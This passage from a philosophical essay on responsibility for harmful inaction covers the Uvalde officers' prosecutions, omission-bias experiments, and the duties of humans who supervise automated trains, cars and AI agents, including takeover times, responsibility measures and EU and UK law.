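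The charge was abandoning or endangering a child, which carries up to two years in a state jail for each count. It doesn't fit neatly into either of the two ways of punishing omissions, because the case depended on what officers should have done, but the state didn't charge them with the killings. Of the 29 counts against Gonzales, 19 concerned children who died and 10 concerned children who survived.

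The state had evidence about what Gonzales knew and where he was. KSAT's *What to know about Adrian Gonzales, an ex-Uvalde CISD officer on trial* (2026) reports that two months before the shooting, he helped teach a course for school police that included a class on responding alone to an active shooter. One of the scenarios was a person walking into a school with a high-powered rifle. On the day of the shooting, he was one of the first four officers to enter the building. Prosecutors told the jury that his failure to act had put the children's lives in danger.

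According to Fox 7 Austin's *Uvalde school shooting*, his lawyers said he had done the best he could with the information he had, radioed for help and helped with evacuations. They called him a scapegoat for the failures of a response that involved hundreds of officers. Their argument was more about whether he had failed in his duty than whether he had one.

The training is good evidence that Gonzales knew what an officer was supposed to do, but it can't show how much he knew about the gunman's location at each moment. Being among the first inside gave him an opportunity that most of the others didn't have, but taking it would have been very dangerous, and a court has to decide how much danger an officer must accept. An officer's job surely requires him to accept more risk than a traveller on a platform, who has no duty to take on an armed man, but it doesn't follow that anything short of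 confronting the gunman is a crime.

Other officers' failures don't show that Gonzales did enough, any more than four idle onlookers excuse a fifth. But the complaint about scapegoats also concerns fairness, and it can be unfair to prosecute only two of nearly 400 officers, even if both did something wrong.

The jury acquitted Gonzales on all 29 counts on 21 January 2026. In 2023, another jury had acquitted Scot Peterson, an officer also tried for not confronting a school gunman. These verdicts don't show that either man behaved well, because a juror who thinks an officer probably should have done more must still acquit him if she has a reasonable doubt that he committed the crime.

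### The case against the chief

Arredondo faces 10 counts and has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say he ignored his training by waiting. According to WHIO's *Former Uvalde school police chief set to appear in court*, he says he followed his training and didn't consider himself the incident commander, although investigators concluded that he was. The dispute is about his role duty. If he was in command, the prosecution can hold him to account for how he directed the others as well as for his own failure to act.

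There is also a dispute about whether the classroom door was locked. Two weeks after the shooting, Arredondo told the Texas Tribune that he had needed a key to get in. The head of the state police later told senators that the door was unlocked. If Arredondo sincerely believed it was locked, his position was like that of the stranger who believes the alarm is out of order. It would then matter whether his belief was reasonable and whether he had an easy way to check it.

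His lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the charges, arguing that the indictment was "vague, uncertain, and indefinite". They said it described children who were already in danger from the gunman and didn't explain how Arredondo had put them in danger. This is Jonathan Bennett's distinction between putting people in danger and leaving them in it. The argument has some force if "endangering" a child means making her less safe than she was, but less if the word covers leaving her in danger despite a duty to get her out of it. The judge refused to dismiss the charges.

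Arredondo also wants 19 employees of U.S. Customs and Border Protection, the agency that includes the Border Patrol, to testify. He says they will show that the agents acted on their own training and experience, not because of his inaction. In a filing described in WHIO's *Former Uvalde school police chief in court to compel federal agents' testimony*, his lawyer, Paul Looney, said the testimony would help determine whether "he alone is responsible for the delay". If the agents would have waited just as long whatever Arredondo did, it is harder to say that his inaction prolonged the danger. But showing that others share responsibility for the delay wouldn't be enough to clear him, because he could still be partly responsible.

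The agency has refused, saying the testimony is unnecessary, would take officers away from their work and might reveal confidential police techniques. Both Arredondo and the district attorney have sued to get agents to testify. In June 2026, Judge Sid Harle set a trial date of 22 February 2027, which KSAT's *Trial date set for former Uvalde school police chief* (2026) called tentative because of these lawsuits. Looney expected the lawsuits to take another eight months to a year, so they would end around the trial date at the earliest. Flooding then postponed a July hearing about the testimony, according to ABC News' *Former Uvalde school police chief's court appearance postponed due to Texas flooding* (2026).

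In November, Harle moved the trial to Corpus Christi and kept the February date (Rhodes, 2026, *Judge Sid Harle moves Pete Arredondo trial to Corpus Christi*). The trial will take place in the courthouse where the jury acquitted Gonzales. Looney has said he thinks the case against his client is weaker than the one against Gonzales.

### When the perpetrators are one's own subordinates

Arredondo's officers didn't shoot anyone. When subordinates do commit crimes, their superior can be criminally responsible under the doctrine of command responsibility for failing to prevent or punish those crimes. Lawyers disagree about whether this makes him guilty of his subordinates' crimes or only of neglecting his own duty.

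Suppose the guard on the platform has a boss, and the boss learns that one of his guards plans to beat up a passenger that evening but does nothing. He knew about the beating, could have stopped it, and had authority over the man who carried it out. It isn't absurd to say that he shares in the guard's crime, especially if the guard took his silence for approval.

Suppose the guard's superior first hears about the beating the next morning and throws the report away. John Gardner's account of complicity requires an accomplice to make a difference to the wrong. On that account, he can't be an accomplice to the beating, because it was over before he did anything. If he lets one beating after another go unpunished, he may well encourage the later ones, but that would make him complicit only in those. For the first beating, it seems more accurate to convict him of failing to punish the guard.

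When a commander knowingly lets his soldiers massacre a village, a court can convict him of neglecting his duty and still punish him severely, because the seriousness of neglecting a duty depends partly on what the duty was meant to prevent. This is a reply to the best argument on the other side, which is that neglect of duty sounds far too mild for such a commander. The conviction would describe what he did without suggesting that he killed the villagers himself. If he gave the order or agreed beforehand not to intervene, he is complicit on any account, and prosecutors don't need a special doctrine to establish that.

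## Do people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action?

Many people who have never studied law share Simester's view that omissions are usually less culpable than the corresponding acts. Psychologists use the term *omission bias* for the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful omission. The word "bias" implies that this tendency is a mistake. That is a moral claim, and we can measure the tendency without accepting it.

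### The tennis player and the salad dressing

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to judge John, a club tennis player who is about to play Ivan, a famous professional, in a tournament final. The winner gets $20,000 and the loser $10,000. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. A stomach ache would keep Ivan awake and give John a chance of winning.

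In two of the endings, John recommends the house dressing, either before Ivan has chosen or after he has ordered a different one. In another, Ivan orders the house dressing unprompted and John says nothing, knowing that a warning would change Ivan's mind. In all three endings, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins.

The students rated John's morality from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 (as immoral as possible in that situation). Thirty-seven of the 57 students (65%) rated his silence as less bad than either recommendation, and only one rated an omission as worse. In a second story, Ellen wants to protect a driver she knows who has caused an accident. Thirty-nine students (68%) thought it worse for her to lie to the police than to say nothing. Among students who made a distinction, the median gap was 25 points.

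The students saw all the endings side by side, so they could easily see that John wanted the same thing in each. If a student explained a difference in her ratings by a difference in intention, the researchers counted her as making no distinction, so the figure of 65% is, if anything, an underestimate.

The share of people who thought speaking was worse than staying silent fell sharply when Spranca and colleagues matched the cases more closely. In the new version, John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself, much as Rachels's Jones is about to drown his cousin when the boy slips. Of the 36 students who read it, 33 said John's intention was the same whether he spoke or not, and only 10 of those 33 thought speaking was more immoral. Most of them therefore agreed with Rachels that doing the harm was no worse than letting it happen. One who saw no moral difference said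 that the silent John merely had "less blood on his hands". The researchers had also changed how they asked the question and left out what happened to Ivan, so the closer match may not explain the whole drop.

### How large is the effect?

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, showed each of 313 Americans only one ending of each story, because people who see both endings may look for a difference they think the researchers expect. The table shows how much higher the average answer was for the act than for the omission, in standard deviations.

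| What people rated | John | Ellen |
|---|---|---|
| How immoral the actor was | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| How much compensation the victim should get | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Whether the actor understood the effect on the victim | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Whether the actor intended it | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Whether the actor regretted it | −0.18 | −0.26 |

A difference of 0.45 is moderate. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, there would be about a 62% chance that a randomly chosen person who read about John's recommendation would judge him more harshly than a randomly chosen person who read about his silence.

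*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples and also found an average effect of 0.45. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be small or fairly large. There were some signs that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

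The average also hides a lot of variation. In a poster on an earlier version of the analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman, in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, had estimated the effect at 0.80 and noted that some studies found almost none, or even the opposite. According to the poster, the effect tends to be larger when

- people compare the act and the omission side by side,
- the person who fails to act has no clear responsibility for the victim,
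- the choice affects the people making the judgment, and
- the outcome is clearly bad.

These patterns are tentative because different statistical models gave conflicting results. We would expect the second pattern from the platform case, where the guard's silence seems much closer to an act than the stranger's.

### Causation, intention and norms

The students' own explanations point to causation. Of the 26 who judged John's silence less harshly and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that he played a smaller causal role when he kept quiet and that this justified their ratings. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame and praise* also cites earlier work that explains omission bias mainly in terms of causation. The replication adds less evidence here than it seems to, because its question about causation was whether John "understood" how his behaviour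 would affect Ivan, which concerns what he knew.

People may think that someone who keeps quiet causes less because the harm would have happened even if he hadn't been there. Spranca and colleagues tested this possibility with a story about a soldier who wants to miss a radio message sending him on a difficult mission. In one ending, the antenna is pointing the wrong way and he leaves it alone. In another, he is blocking the antenna by standing next to it, and he doesn't move. Both are omissions, but 14 of 27 people thought the second was worse, and nobody thought the first was. Only the second soldier would have received the message if he had been standing somewhere else. So people seem to care whether the harm would have happened without the person there, as well as whether he moved. By the same reasoning, they would probably think worse of a man who knows he is leaning against the alarm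 and stays there than of one who stands beside it.

A second explanation is that people infer a weaker intention from an omission. The replication supports this, especially for Ellen. Someone who reads only that she kept quiet may reasonably think she wanted to spare a neighbour, not to harm the other driver. It would then be sensible to judge her less harshly. But intention can't be the whole explanation, since 10 of the 33 students who thought John's intention was the same still thought it worse for him to speak.

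The third explanation is that the acts in these stories break rules, while the omissions often don't. Everyone knows that it is wrong to lie to the police, but one student thought Ellen had a right to mind her own business. In *Is there really an omission effect?*, Willemsen and Reuter (2016) argue that earlier studies didn't ensure that the act and the omission broke equivalent norms. When they matched the norms, the effect disappeared, even when the person foresaw and intended the harm.

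This is the most serious challenge to the idea that people simply mind omissions less, but it is hard to decide when two norms are equivalent. If they count as equivalent only when people think it equally bad to break them, we shouldn't be surprised that people then judge the act and the omission alike. We would need another way to compare the norms, such as the penalties a workplace sets for breaking each one.

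The explanations also overlap. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) gives experimental evidence that norms help determine which omissions people regard as causes. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) describes a broader "Norm Effect", in which people's judgments about causation are influenced by whether someone has broken a norm. Experimenters have found this effect with many kinds of norm. So people may think John's silence caused little because they think he had no duty to speak. In that case, we can't tell which explanation is right by asking them about causation.

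Norms may also explain a result about bystanders. Spranca and colleagues asked 32 people about a woman who stays silent while the police charge the wrong driver after an accident. They excluded 12 who saw no moral difference between any of the questionnaire's endings or gave irrelevant reasons for a difference. Of the other 20, nine thought her silence was less bad because it was the police's responsibility to find out who was at fault. Although people are slower to help when others are present, only one thought her silence was less bad because another witness had also kept quiet.

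### Choosing and judging

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, argue that people's preference for omissions in their own choices is separate from their tendency to judge others' omissions less harshly, and that the second explains the first. We choose harmful omissions, they argue, because we expect others to condemn them less. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes their experiment, in which one player divided money and could leave a selfish default in place by doing nothing. Players did this more often when somebody could punish them. The article also reports a new experiment that found no omission effect in how generously people behaved, although it says there might still be one in how people judge others.

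Leniency toward harmful inaction can hurt a group. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment norms*, 580 people played a game in which they could harm another player by taking from him or by failing to repair his loss. They preferred to punish acts, even in a version where punishing omissions was the better strategy for the group. They still punished omissions a good deal, so they didn't regard failing to repair the loss as innocent.

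### Moving the rock

One story that Spranca and colleagues used closely resembles the philosophers' example of a vehicle on a slope. An angry man wants his neighbour's parked car to roll down a hill. He can push it or, if its brakes are faulty, he can move a rock out of its path or fail to put one there. Of 27 people, 18 thought moving a rock was worse than failing to put one there, but only 9 thought pushing the car was worse than moving the rock. Nobody made the opposite judgments.

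So more people saw a moral difference between removing a barrier and standing by than between removing a barrier and pushing. This is a problem for anyone who says that removing a barrier is always just a way of allowing harm and also relies on ordinary judgments to show that allowing is less bad. The question was about morality, so the result doesn't show that people would *call* moving the rock "doing harm". Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014) found that people treat removing a barrier as a category of its own. Experiments that compare only acts and omissions will tend to miss this, because they have to count moving the rock as an act.

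Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) also found evidence that thinking conduct is bad makes people more likely to describe it as doing rather than allowing. This is a problem for arguments that rely on cases like McMahan's respirator. We say that an enemy who switches off the respirator kills the patient, while a doctor who does so lets him die. If we say this partly because we already condemn the enemy, we can't use the difference between killing and letting die to explain why he deserves condemnation.

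The influence probably has limits. However badly we think of the stranger on the platform, we wouldn't say that he beat the man. Moral opinion seems most likely to matter in unclear cases, such as nets and respirators, but philosophers often use these cases to locate the line between doing and allowing.

### Is it a mistake to blame omissions less?

Spranca and colleagues think people do, and that this is a mistake. They follow Bennett and the utilitarians Peter Singer and R.M. Hare in holding that acts and omissions do not differ morally when intentions, knowledge and outcomes are the same. On their view, people who blame someone less for keeping quiet are misapplying a rule, like a student who learns that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height and then uses that formula on a trapezoid. The mistake is also convenient, because it lets us feel innocent while ignoring suffering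 we could easily relieve.

But the experiments don't show that this view of morality is right. Someone who thinks that doing harm is worse could accept all the figures and say that 65% of the students judged John correctly. Spranca and colleagues reply that intuitions about cases can mislead, even those of philosophers. That is true, but the judgment that John's silence is just as bad could be mistaken for the same reason.

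Their medical experiment is better evidence of a mistake. In it, an infection has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would prevent this, but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Each of the 48 participants rated the options as a doctor, as the patient and as a public health official. In 19 of the 144 comparisons (13%), they preferred to do nothing. When the researchers swapped the percentages, participants preferred the riskier procedure in only 3 of 144. A patient who chooses the higher risk for herself isn't respecting anyone else's rights, and if she only wants to avoid brain damage, she has made the wrong choice. So reluctance to act can lead some people to make the wrong choice, but it doesn't follow that we are mistaken to blame John less for harming *someone else* by keeping quiet.

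Another reply, which Colombo gives, is that the distinction is a useful rule of thumb because it tracks real differences in typical cases. People who do harm usually know what they are doing, want the result and make some effort to bring it about, while people who fail to prevent harm are often ignorant or distracted. Spranca and colleagues accept that people might make better judgments overall by sticking to the distinction, though they doubt it. This reply is a good defence of the general habit, but it gives little reason to blame John less, since we know exactly what he wanted and what he knew.

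Most of these experiments also can't test Quinn's doctrine about when doing harm is justified, because John, like Smith and Jones, has no good reason for what he does. Trolley cases are closer to what Quinn had in mind. But as *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) explains, the usual versions require people to act to save the greater number, so when someone refuses, we can't tell whether they object to the sacrifice or just to acting.

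Spranca and colleagues avoided this problem by varying which choice endangered more people. A mechanic can leave a runaway train on its track or switch it to another. Three men are at the end of one track and two are at the end of the other. Of the 32 students who gave usable answers, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards the three men than to leave it heading for them. But only two students thought it better to leave the train heading for three men than to switch it towards two. We would expect this pattern if people object somewhat to doing harm but think that saving one more person usually outweighs that objection.

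A tendency to blame harmful inaction less would still be a pattern in what people believe. Learning why they believe it can give us a reason to trust the belief less, for instance if they excuse omissions because they want others to excuse their own. If they excuse omissions because no norm requires anyone to act, we have to ask whether there should be such a norm, and we can't answer that with a survey. In a city where most travellers look away, people might well blame the stranger less for not pressing the alarm, but the man on the ground would have just as good a reason to want him to press it.

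## What is a person who supervises an automated system responsible for?

Suppose the railway company switches to automated trains. The guard's job is now to watch the train doors on his screens and press a stop button if they close on anyone. This makes him a supervisor, a person assigned to watch an automated system and step in when it makes a mistake. One evening the doors close on a man's coat, the train pulls away, and the man breaks his ribs. The guard sees it all happen and doesn't press the button.

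The supervisor has a duty that comes with his role, so he is still more like the earlier guard than the stranger. But there is now no attacker, and if the train isn't capable of wrongdoing, he can't be its accomplice, just as the stranger couldn't be an accomplice to the falling advertising board. So either he is responsible only for not pressing the button, or what the train did somehow counts as his own act, depending on how he is connected to the train.

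- He may *watch* the system and be able to override it. If he does nothing while the train drags the man along, he fails to prevent the harm.
- He may *approve* each action, so that the train leaves only when he presses "depart". If he presses it while a coat is caught in the doors, he can't say that he merely let the train go.
- He may have *deployed* the system, meaning that he put it into service or switched it on. The manager who bought the trains did this, and so does a car owner who turns on the self-driving mode.

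Watching an automated system can differ very little from approving its actions. Suppose the company changes the software so that the train leaves after ten seconds unless the guard presses "hold". He sees the same pictures and makes the same decision as before, but he now lets the train leave by doing nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that this is sometimes the only real difference between watching and approving. It would be strange if the company could make a careless guard much less blameworthy by changing a default setting. The setting does matter for safety, though, because if the guard faints, the trains will now leave unwatched instead of waiting.

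### When the machine's act counts as one's own

Someone who switched the system on for his own purposes resembles Quinn's train passenger. Quinn thinks the passenger does harm because he controls the train and intends it to carry on. Woollard (2023) argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that control and intention together are neither sufficient nor necessary for doing harm through an object. If a log is rolling towards my enemy, and I could stop it but don't because I want it to hit him, I only let it hit him. And if my car skids towards a pedestrian and I am too frightened to swerve, I do harm, although I never intended the car to carry on.

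According to Woollard, we treat a driver's car as an extension of his body, so what the car does counts as something he does. We have had a long time to get used to this, but nobody has the same relationship to a driverless car. Woollard thinks there may be no fact yet about whether what a driverless car does counts as something its owner, its passenger or its programmer does. We may have to settle this by convention, and we could even agree to treat the car as an agent in its own right.

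She doesn't think every convention would be acceptable. Suppose a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. The car must obviously stop, even though the passenger will then die. The simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm, so we can't just say that the rules against doing harm don't apply to machines.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the rules are for. If they protect the victim's moral status, a machine can violate that status just as a person can. If they reflect the agent's point of view, they may not apply to machines, which have no experiences.

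The permission to *allow* harm is harder to extend to driverless cars. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an empty driverless car could save the crowd only by hitting him. Woollard leaves open whether killing him would be permissible. But if it were, she thinks we could require the car to do it, although we couldn't require this of a human driver. People need permission to allow harm so that their bodies remain their own, and an empty car has no such claim. The requirement also wouldn't give the programmers an extra task, since they have to decide how the car will react anyway. The case is different if the car has passengers, because it would be putting *their* bodies at risk.

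A designer can hardly claim that his machine merely let a harm happen. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whom Woollard discusses, say it is hard to see why designing and deploying a machine to kill someone would be less wrong than killing that person oneself.

Convention seems a good way to decide who has to insure a driverless car. It seems less able to settle whether a commuter who types in an address and falls asleep has killed the pedestrian his car runs over. But we may not need to settle this to know what he should do if he wakes in time to stop the car. Like the woman with the poisoned teapot, he created the danger, so he has a stronger duty to stop it than a stranger would.

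### How far a warned driver travels

A supervisor is to blame for not stepping in only if he could have. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews research on drivers who hand control to a car and must take it back when the car signals them to. It defines takeover time as the interval between the signal and the driver's first conscious input. One analysis it describes found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

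At 110 km/h, a car covers about 30.6 metres a second. So before the average driver does anything at all, it has travelled

30.6 × 2.72 ≈ 83 metres.

With the slowest average, the vehicle would travel about 605 metres. The review also calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and in that time the vehicle would travel 35 metres. Because the averages differ so much, we should be wary of any verdict that depends on just one of them.

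Some cars give far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which one car warned its driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds. A driver who relied on the warning and took 2.72 seconds to touch the wheel would do so more than two seconds after the car left its lane.

According to the same article, 2.72 seconds is generally considered the minimum a driver needs to take over safely, but that figure is an average, so some drivers need longer. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.62, in a simulator experiment with 30 people. If the times were roughly normally distributed, about three quarters of them were longer than 2.72 seconds.

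A driver can also touch the wheel before knowing what to do with it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 214 metres in seven seconds.

Clarke's test for omissions is whether the person could have done the thing had he intended to. A driver whose automated car gives him half a second's warning fails this test if he couldn't have known of the danger sooner. But if his job was to watch the road, he could perhaps have seen the car drifting before the warning. So we can't apply the test until we know whether he had a duty to watch the road or only a duty to respond to warnings.

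### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

A duty to watch is hard to fulfil. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small regular steps, and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the two-hour session went on, and were already missing more after the first half hour. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation gives people this kind of work, because it takes over the tasks that kept them alert and leaves them to watch for rare failures.

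Psychologists disagree about why attention fades. Some think the effort of sustained watching wears people out, while others think the task gives the mind so little to do that it wanders. People also learn how rare signals are, and then need stronger evidence before they believe they have seen one.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an operator who supervises an automated system in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that one of the 30 milk tanks is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About 3,900 of these alerts are correct each month, but about once a month a sensor fails and reports that a full tank is empty. An operator who suspected every alert would find nearly all of them correct, and it would be surprising if he stayed suspicious.

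This doesn't excuse every lapse. A driver who knows that his attention fades can take breaks, and he has more reason to make the effort than the dairy worker because his mistake could kill someone. But it does change what we should blame him for. A driver who gets out his phone in the first five minutes has chosen not to do his job, while one whose mind drifts in the third hour despite his best efforts is like the guard whose attention wandered for a minute.

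### Looking away, or a job nobody could do

When a supervisor couldn't have stepped in at the crucial moment, someone may still be to blame for an earlier choice. That choice may be the supervisor's own, as with the sleeping guard. A driver who started watching a film can't excuse himself by saying he had only one second left when he looked up, since he would have had more time if he had been looking at the road.

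The earlier choice may also be his employer's. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as editing files and sending payments, and has an employee approve each step. The agent proposes 400 steps an hour, so he has nine seconds for each, and many would take a minute to understand. By lunchtime he is approving everything. Later, the agent wipes a customer's records in a step he approved. Approving it was an act, not an omission, and in one sense he could have refused. But he couldn't have examined every step properly at that speed, and the company knew, or should have known, how quickly the steps arrived.

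Douer and Meyer describe a related problem, in which an operator has a role but lacks the authority to carry it out. If our employee may reject a step but loses his job when he slows the agent down, he doesn't really have the authority to reject it.

The employer's fault doesn't automatically cancel the employee's. If he realizes after a week that he isn't checking anything, he ought to tell somebody, and he is to blame if he keeps quiet because the work is easy. He is less to blame, perhaps not at all, if he complained and the company told him to carry on. If an ordinary conscientious person couldn't do such a job for a whole shift, most of the blame for a missed error belongs to whoever designed the job.

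Such choices are ordinary. At the dairy, two people work 12-hour shifts in the control room, but they also have to connect pipes to the milk trucks and check faults around the plant, so sometimes only one of them is watching the screens.

### A worker with a share of zero

Douer and Meyer propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a combined system of human and machine does. It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain we are about something. If X can turn out in several ways, each with probability p(x), its entropy is

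H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1, and something certain to happen has an entropy of 0. Let X be the person's decision and Y the machine's recommendation. H(X|Y) is how uncertain we still are about his decision once we know what the machine recommended. When his decision settles what the system does, his causal share is

H(X|Y) / H(X).

For example, suppose a machine recommends approving half of all loans and refusing the other half. If the clerk always follows its advice, his share is 0. If he departs from it 1% of the time, equally often for approvals and refusals, his share is 0.08, and at 10% it is 0.47. If he ignores the machine, his share is 1.

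The measure gives the dairy operator a share of 0, at least if he works as he should. When an alert arrives, the probability that the tank really is empty is 99.975%. The operator may remember filling the tank recently, but Douer and colleagues assume that his memory is right only nine times in ten. So even if he thinks there is still milk in the tank, it is empty with a probability of 99.775%. He can climb up and look, which wastes 750 shekels' worth of production time if the tank is empty, or he can flush it, which costs an average of 5,040 shekels if it is full. The expected costs are then

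- 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels for looking, and
- 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels for flushing.

He should therefore flush the tank every time. The alert then completely determines what he does, so H(X|Y) and his share of the responsibility are both 0. Yet when the researchers described a case in which an operator had followed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk, two of the factory's managers held the operator fully responsible.

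The managers' verdict may have been reasonable, although it looks unfair. The shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank usually lasts four hours, so anyone who knew this should have been almost sure that the alert was false. The calculation treats every memory as equally unreliable and leaves out the option of phoning the supervisor. The operator deserves no blame for following the alert if he had no reason to doubt it, but the figure of 0 can't show that he had no such reason.

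Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the operator a degree of responsibility of 1, because the milk would have been fine if he hadn't pressed the button. This and Douer and Meyer's figure can both be right, because Chockler and Halpern measure how much one particular outcome depended on him, while Douer and Meyer measure how much he adds on average over all the alerts he is likely to receive.

For the same reason, we can't use the measure to decide who deserves blame. A clerk who tosses a coin has a share of 1, though he contributes nothing useful. An approver who examines every recommendation and agrees with all of them has a share of 0, and so does one who approves them all without reading them. But only the first was doing his job, and he would have caught a serious error if there had been one.

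The measure is more useful for deciding whether it is worth having a person supervise a system. Douer and Meyer modelled a weapon whose operator makes the final decision on each target. They assumed that he is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the machine is and wants the same results as its designers. His share of the responsibility falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good as he is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to 0 if it is three times as good. They conclude that keeping a human "in the loop" can be an empty gesture, and recommend involving people where they know something the machine doesn't. Their model doesn't include time, so we can't use it to judge whether the operator would have been quick enough to stop a mistake.

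### Is there a responsibility gap?

If the supervisor contributed nothing and the machine can't be blamed, perhaps nobody is responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*. He argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns from experience can't fully predict or control what it will do, so it can be unfair to hold them responsible for it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons that commit what would otherwise be war crimes. The programmers may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable, the officer who ordered its use didn't choose its target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine.

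Sparrow's argument seems weakest about the officer. An officer who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict whom it will attack takes a serious risk with other people's lives, and we can blame him for that whatever the weapon then does. Similarly, if a man releases a dangerous dog in a crowded station, the fact that he didn't choose whom it would bite hardly excuses him.

Other philosophers deny that there has to be a gap. According to Woollard, Sven Nyholm thinks we can avoid a gap if people keep the ability to adjust a machine's settings and switch it off. On his view, we should then treat the machine as working under supervision and hold the people in charge responsible, as we do in human hierarchies. Christian List argues that it is feasible to design machines that make moral judgments and are themselves responsible.

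Nyholm's proposal works only if the people in charge can use the controls they have. An off switch is little help to a driver with half a second's warning. List's proposal might fill the gap in theory, but a victim who wants a sincere apology may not be satisfied with a machine, which List himself thinks would have no feelings.

Sometimes we should accept that nobody is to blame. If a company tests a system thoroughly, a supervisor watches it carefully, and it fails in a way that no one could reasonably have foreseen, the victim has been unlucky, though he may still deserve compensation. It is more troubling when fifty people each take a small shortcut and somebody dies as a result, though no one did anything very bad. The harm is then much more serious than any one person's fault, which can happen even when no machines are involved.

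### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for a kind of control meant to prevent responsibility gaps. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control to machines.

1. *Tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
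2. *Tracing*: it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and appreciates his own moral responsibility for its effects.

Suppose the sensors on our train doors can't detect thin cloth. The company wants the train to wait if anyone is caught, but the train doesn't respond to a coat in the doors, so tracking fails. Now suppose the engineers know about this flaw but think safety is the guard's responsibility, while the guard accepts that responsibility but doesn't know about the flaw. Then tracing fails too, because no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Adding a second guard with the same training wouldn't solve either problem.

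On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can intervene while it runs. An engineer who understood the doors and took responsibility for them could satisfy the second condition from her office. That seems right about a well-designed lift. But it means we can't infer that a *supervisor* had any control over a system just because the system was under human control. We also can't use the conditions to decide whom to blame when they aren't met. If nobody understood the doors, we still have to ask whose job it was to make sure somebody did.

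### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts most of these duties on companies rather than on the people who supervise the systems. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the Act generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

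Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. An employer who gives someone nine seconds to check each of an agent's steps would seem to violate this rule, if the agent counts as high-risk. But the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

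Requiring an overseer to be "able" to stop a system is sensible, but an organization could meet this requirement on paper with a button and a training course. It would be better to test whether overseers catch errors, for instance by inserting a few deliberate ones. Having errors to find might also help them stay alert.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" while an authorized car drives itself. The user-in-charge generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The company behind the self-driving system must answer to regulators for how the car drives, but the user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

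The car can end his immunity by issuing a "transition demand", a request to take back control within a set period. When that period ends, he is responsible for the driving again. This fits the ability condition well if the period is long enough. If the law lets someone stop watching the road, he can't reasonably be blamed for what he didn't see, but he can be blamed for ignoring an alarm. If he doesn't hear the alarm because he has drunk himself unconscious, he is in the same position as Kleinig's lifeguard.

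## Who is blamed when a supervisor fails to stop a machine?

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and the supervisor whose job was to watch the road never touched the wheel. People who read about such a crash usually blame both the supervisor and the car, but they tend to blame the supervisor more.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) studied this with stories about cars that have two drivers. The main driver drives, and the backup driver watches and must correct any mistakes. Either driver can be a person or a machine. In a Tesla on Autopilot, for example, the main driver is a machine and the backup is a person. In every story the car kills a pedestrian, in one of two ways.

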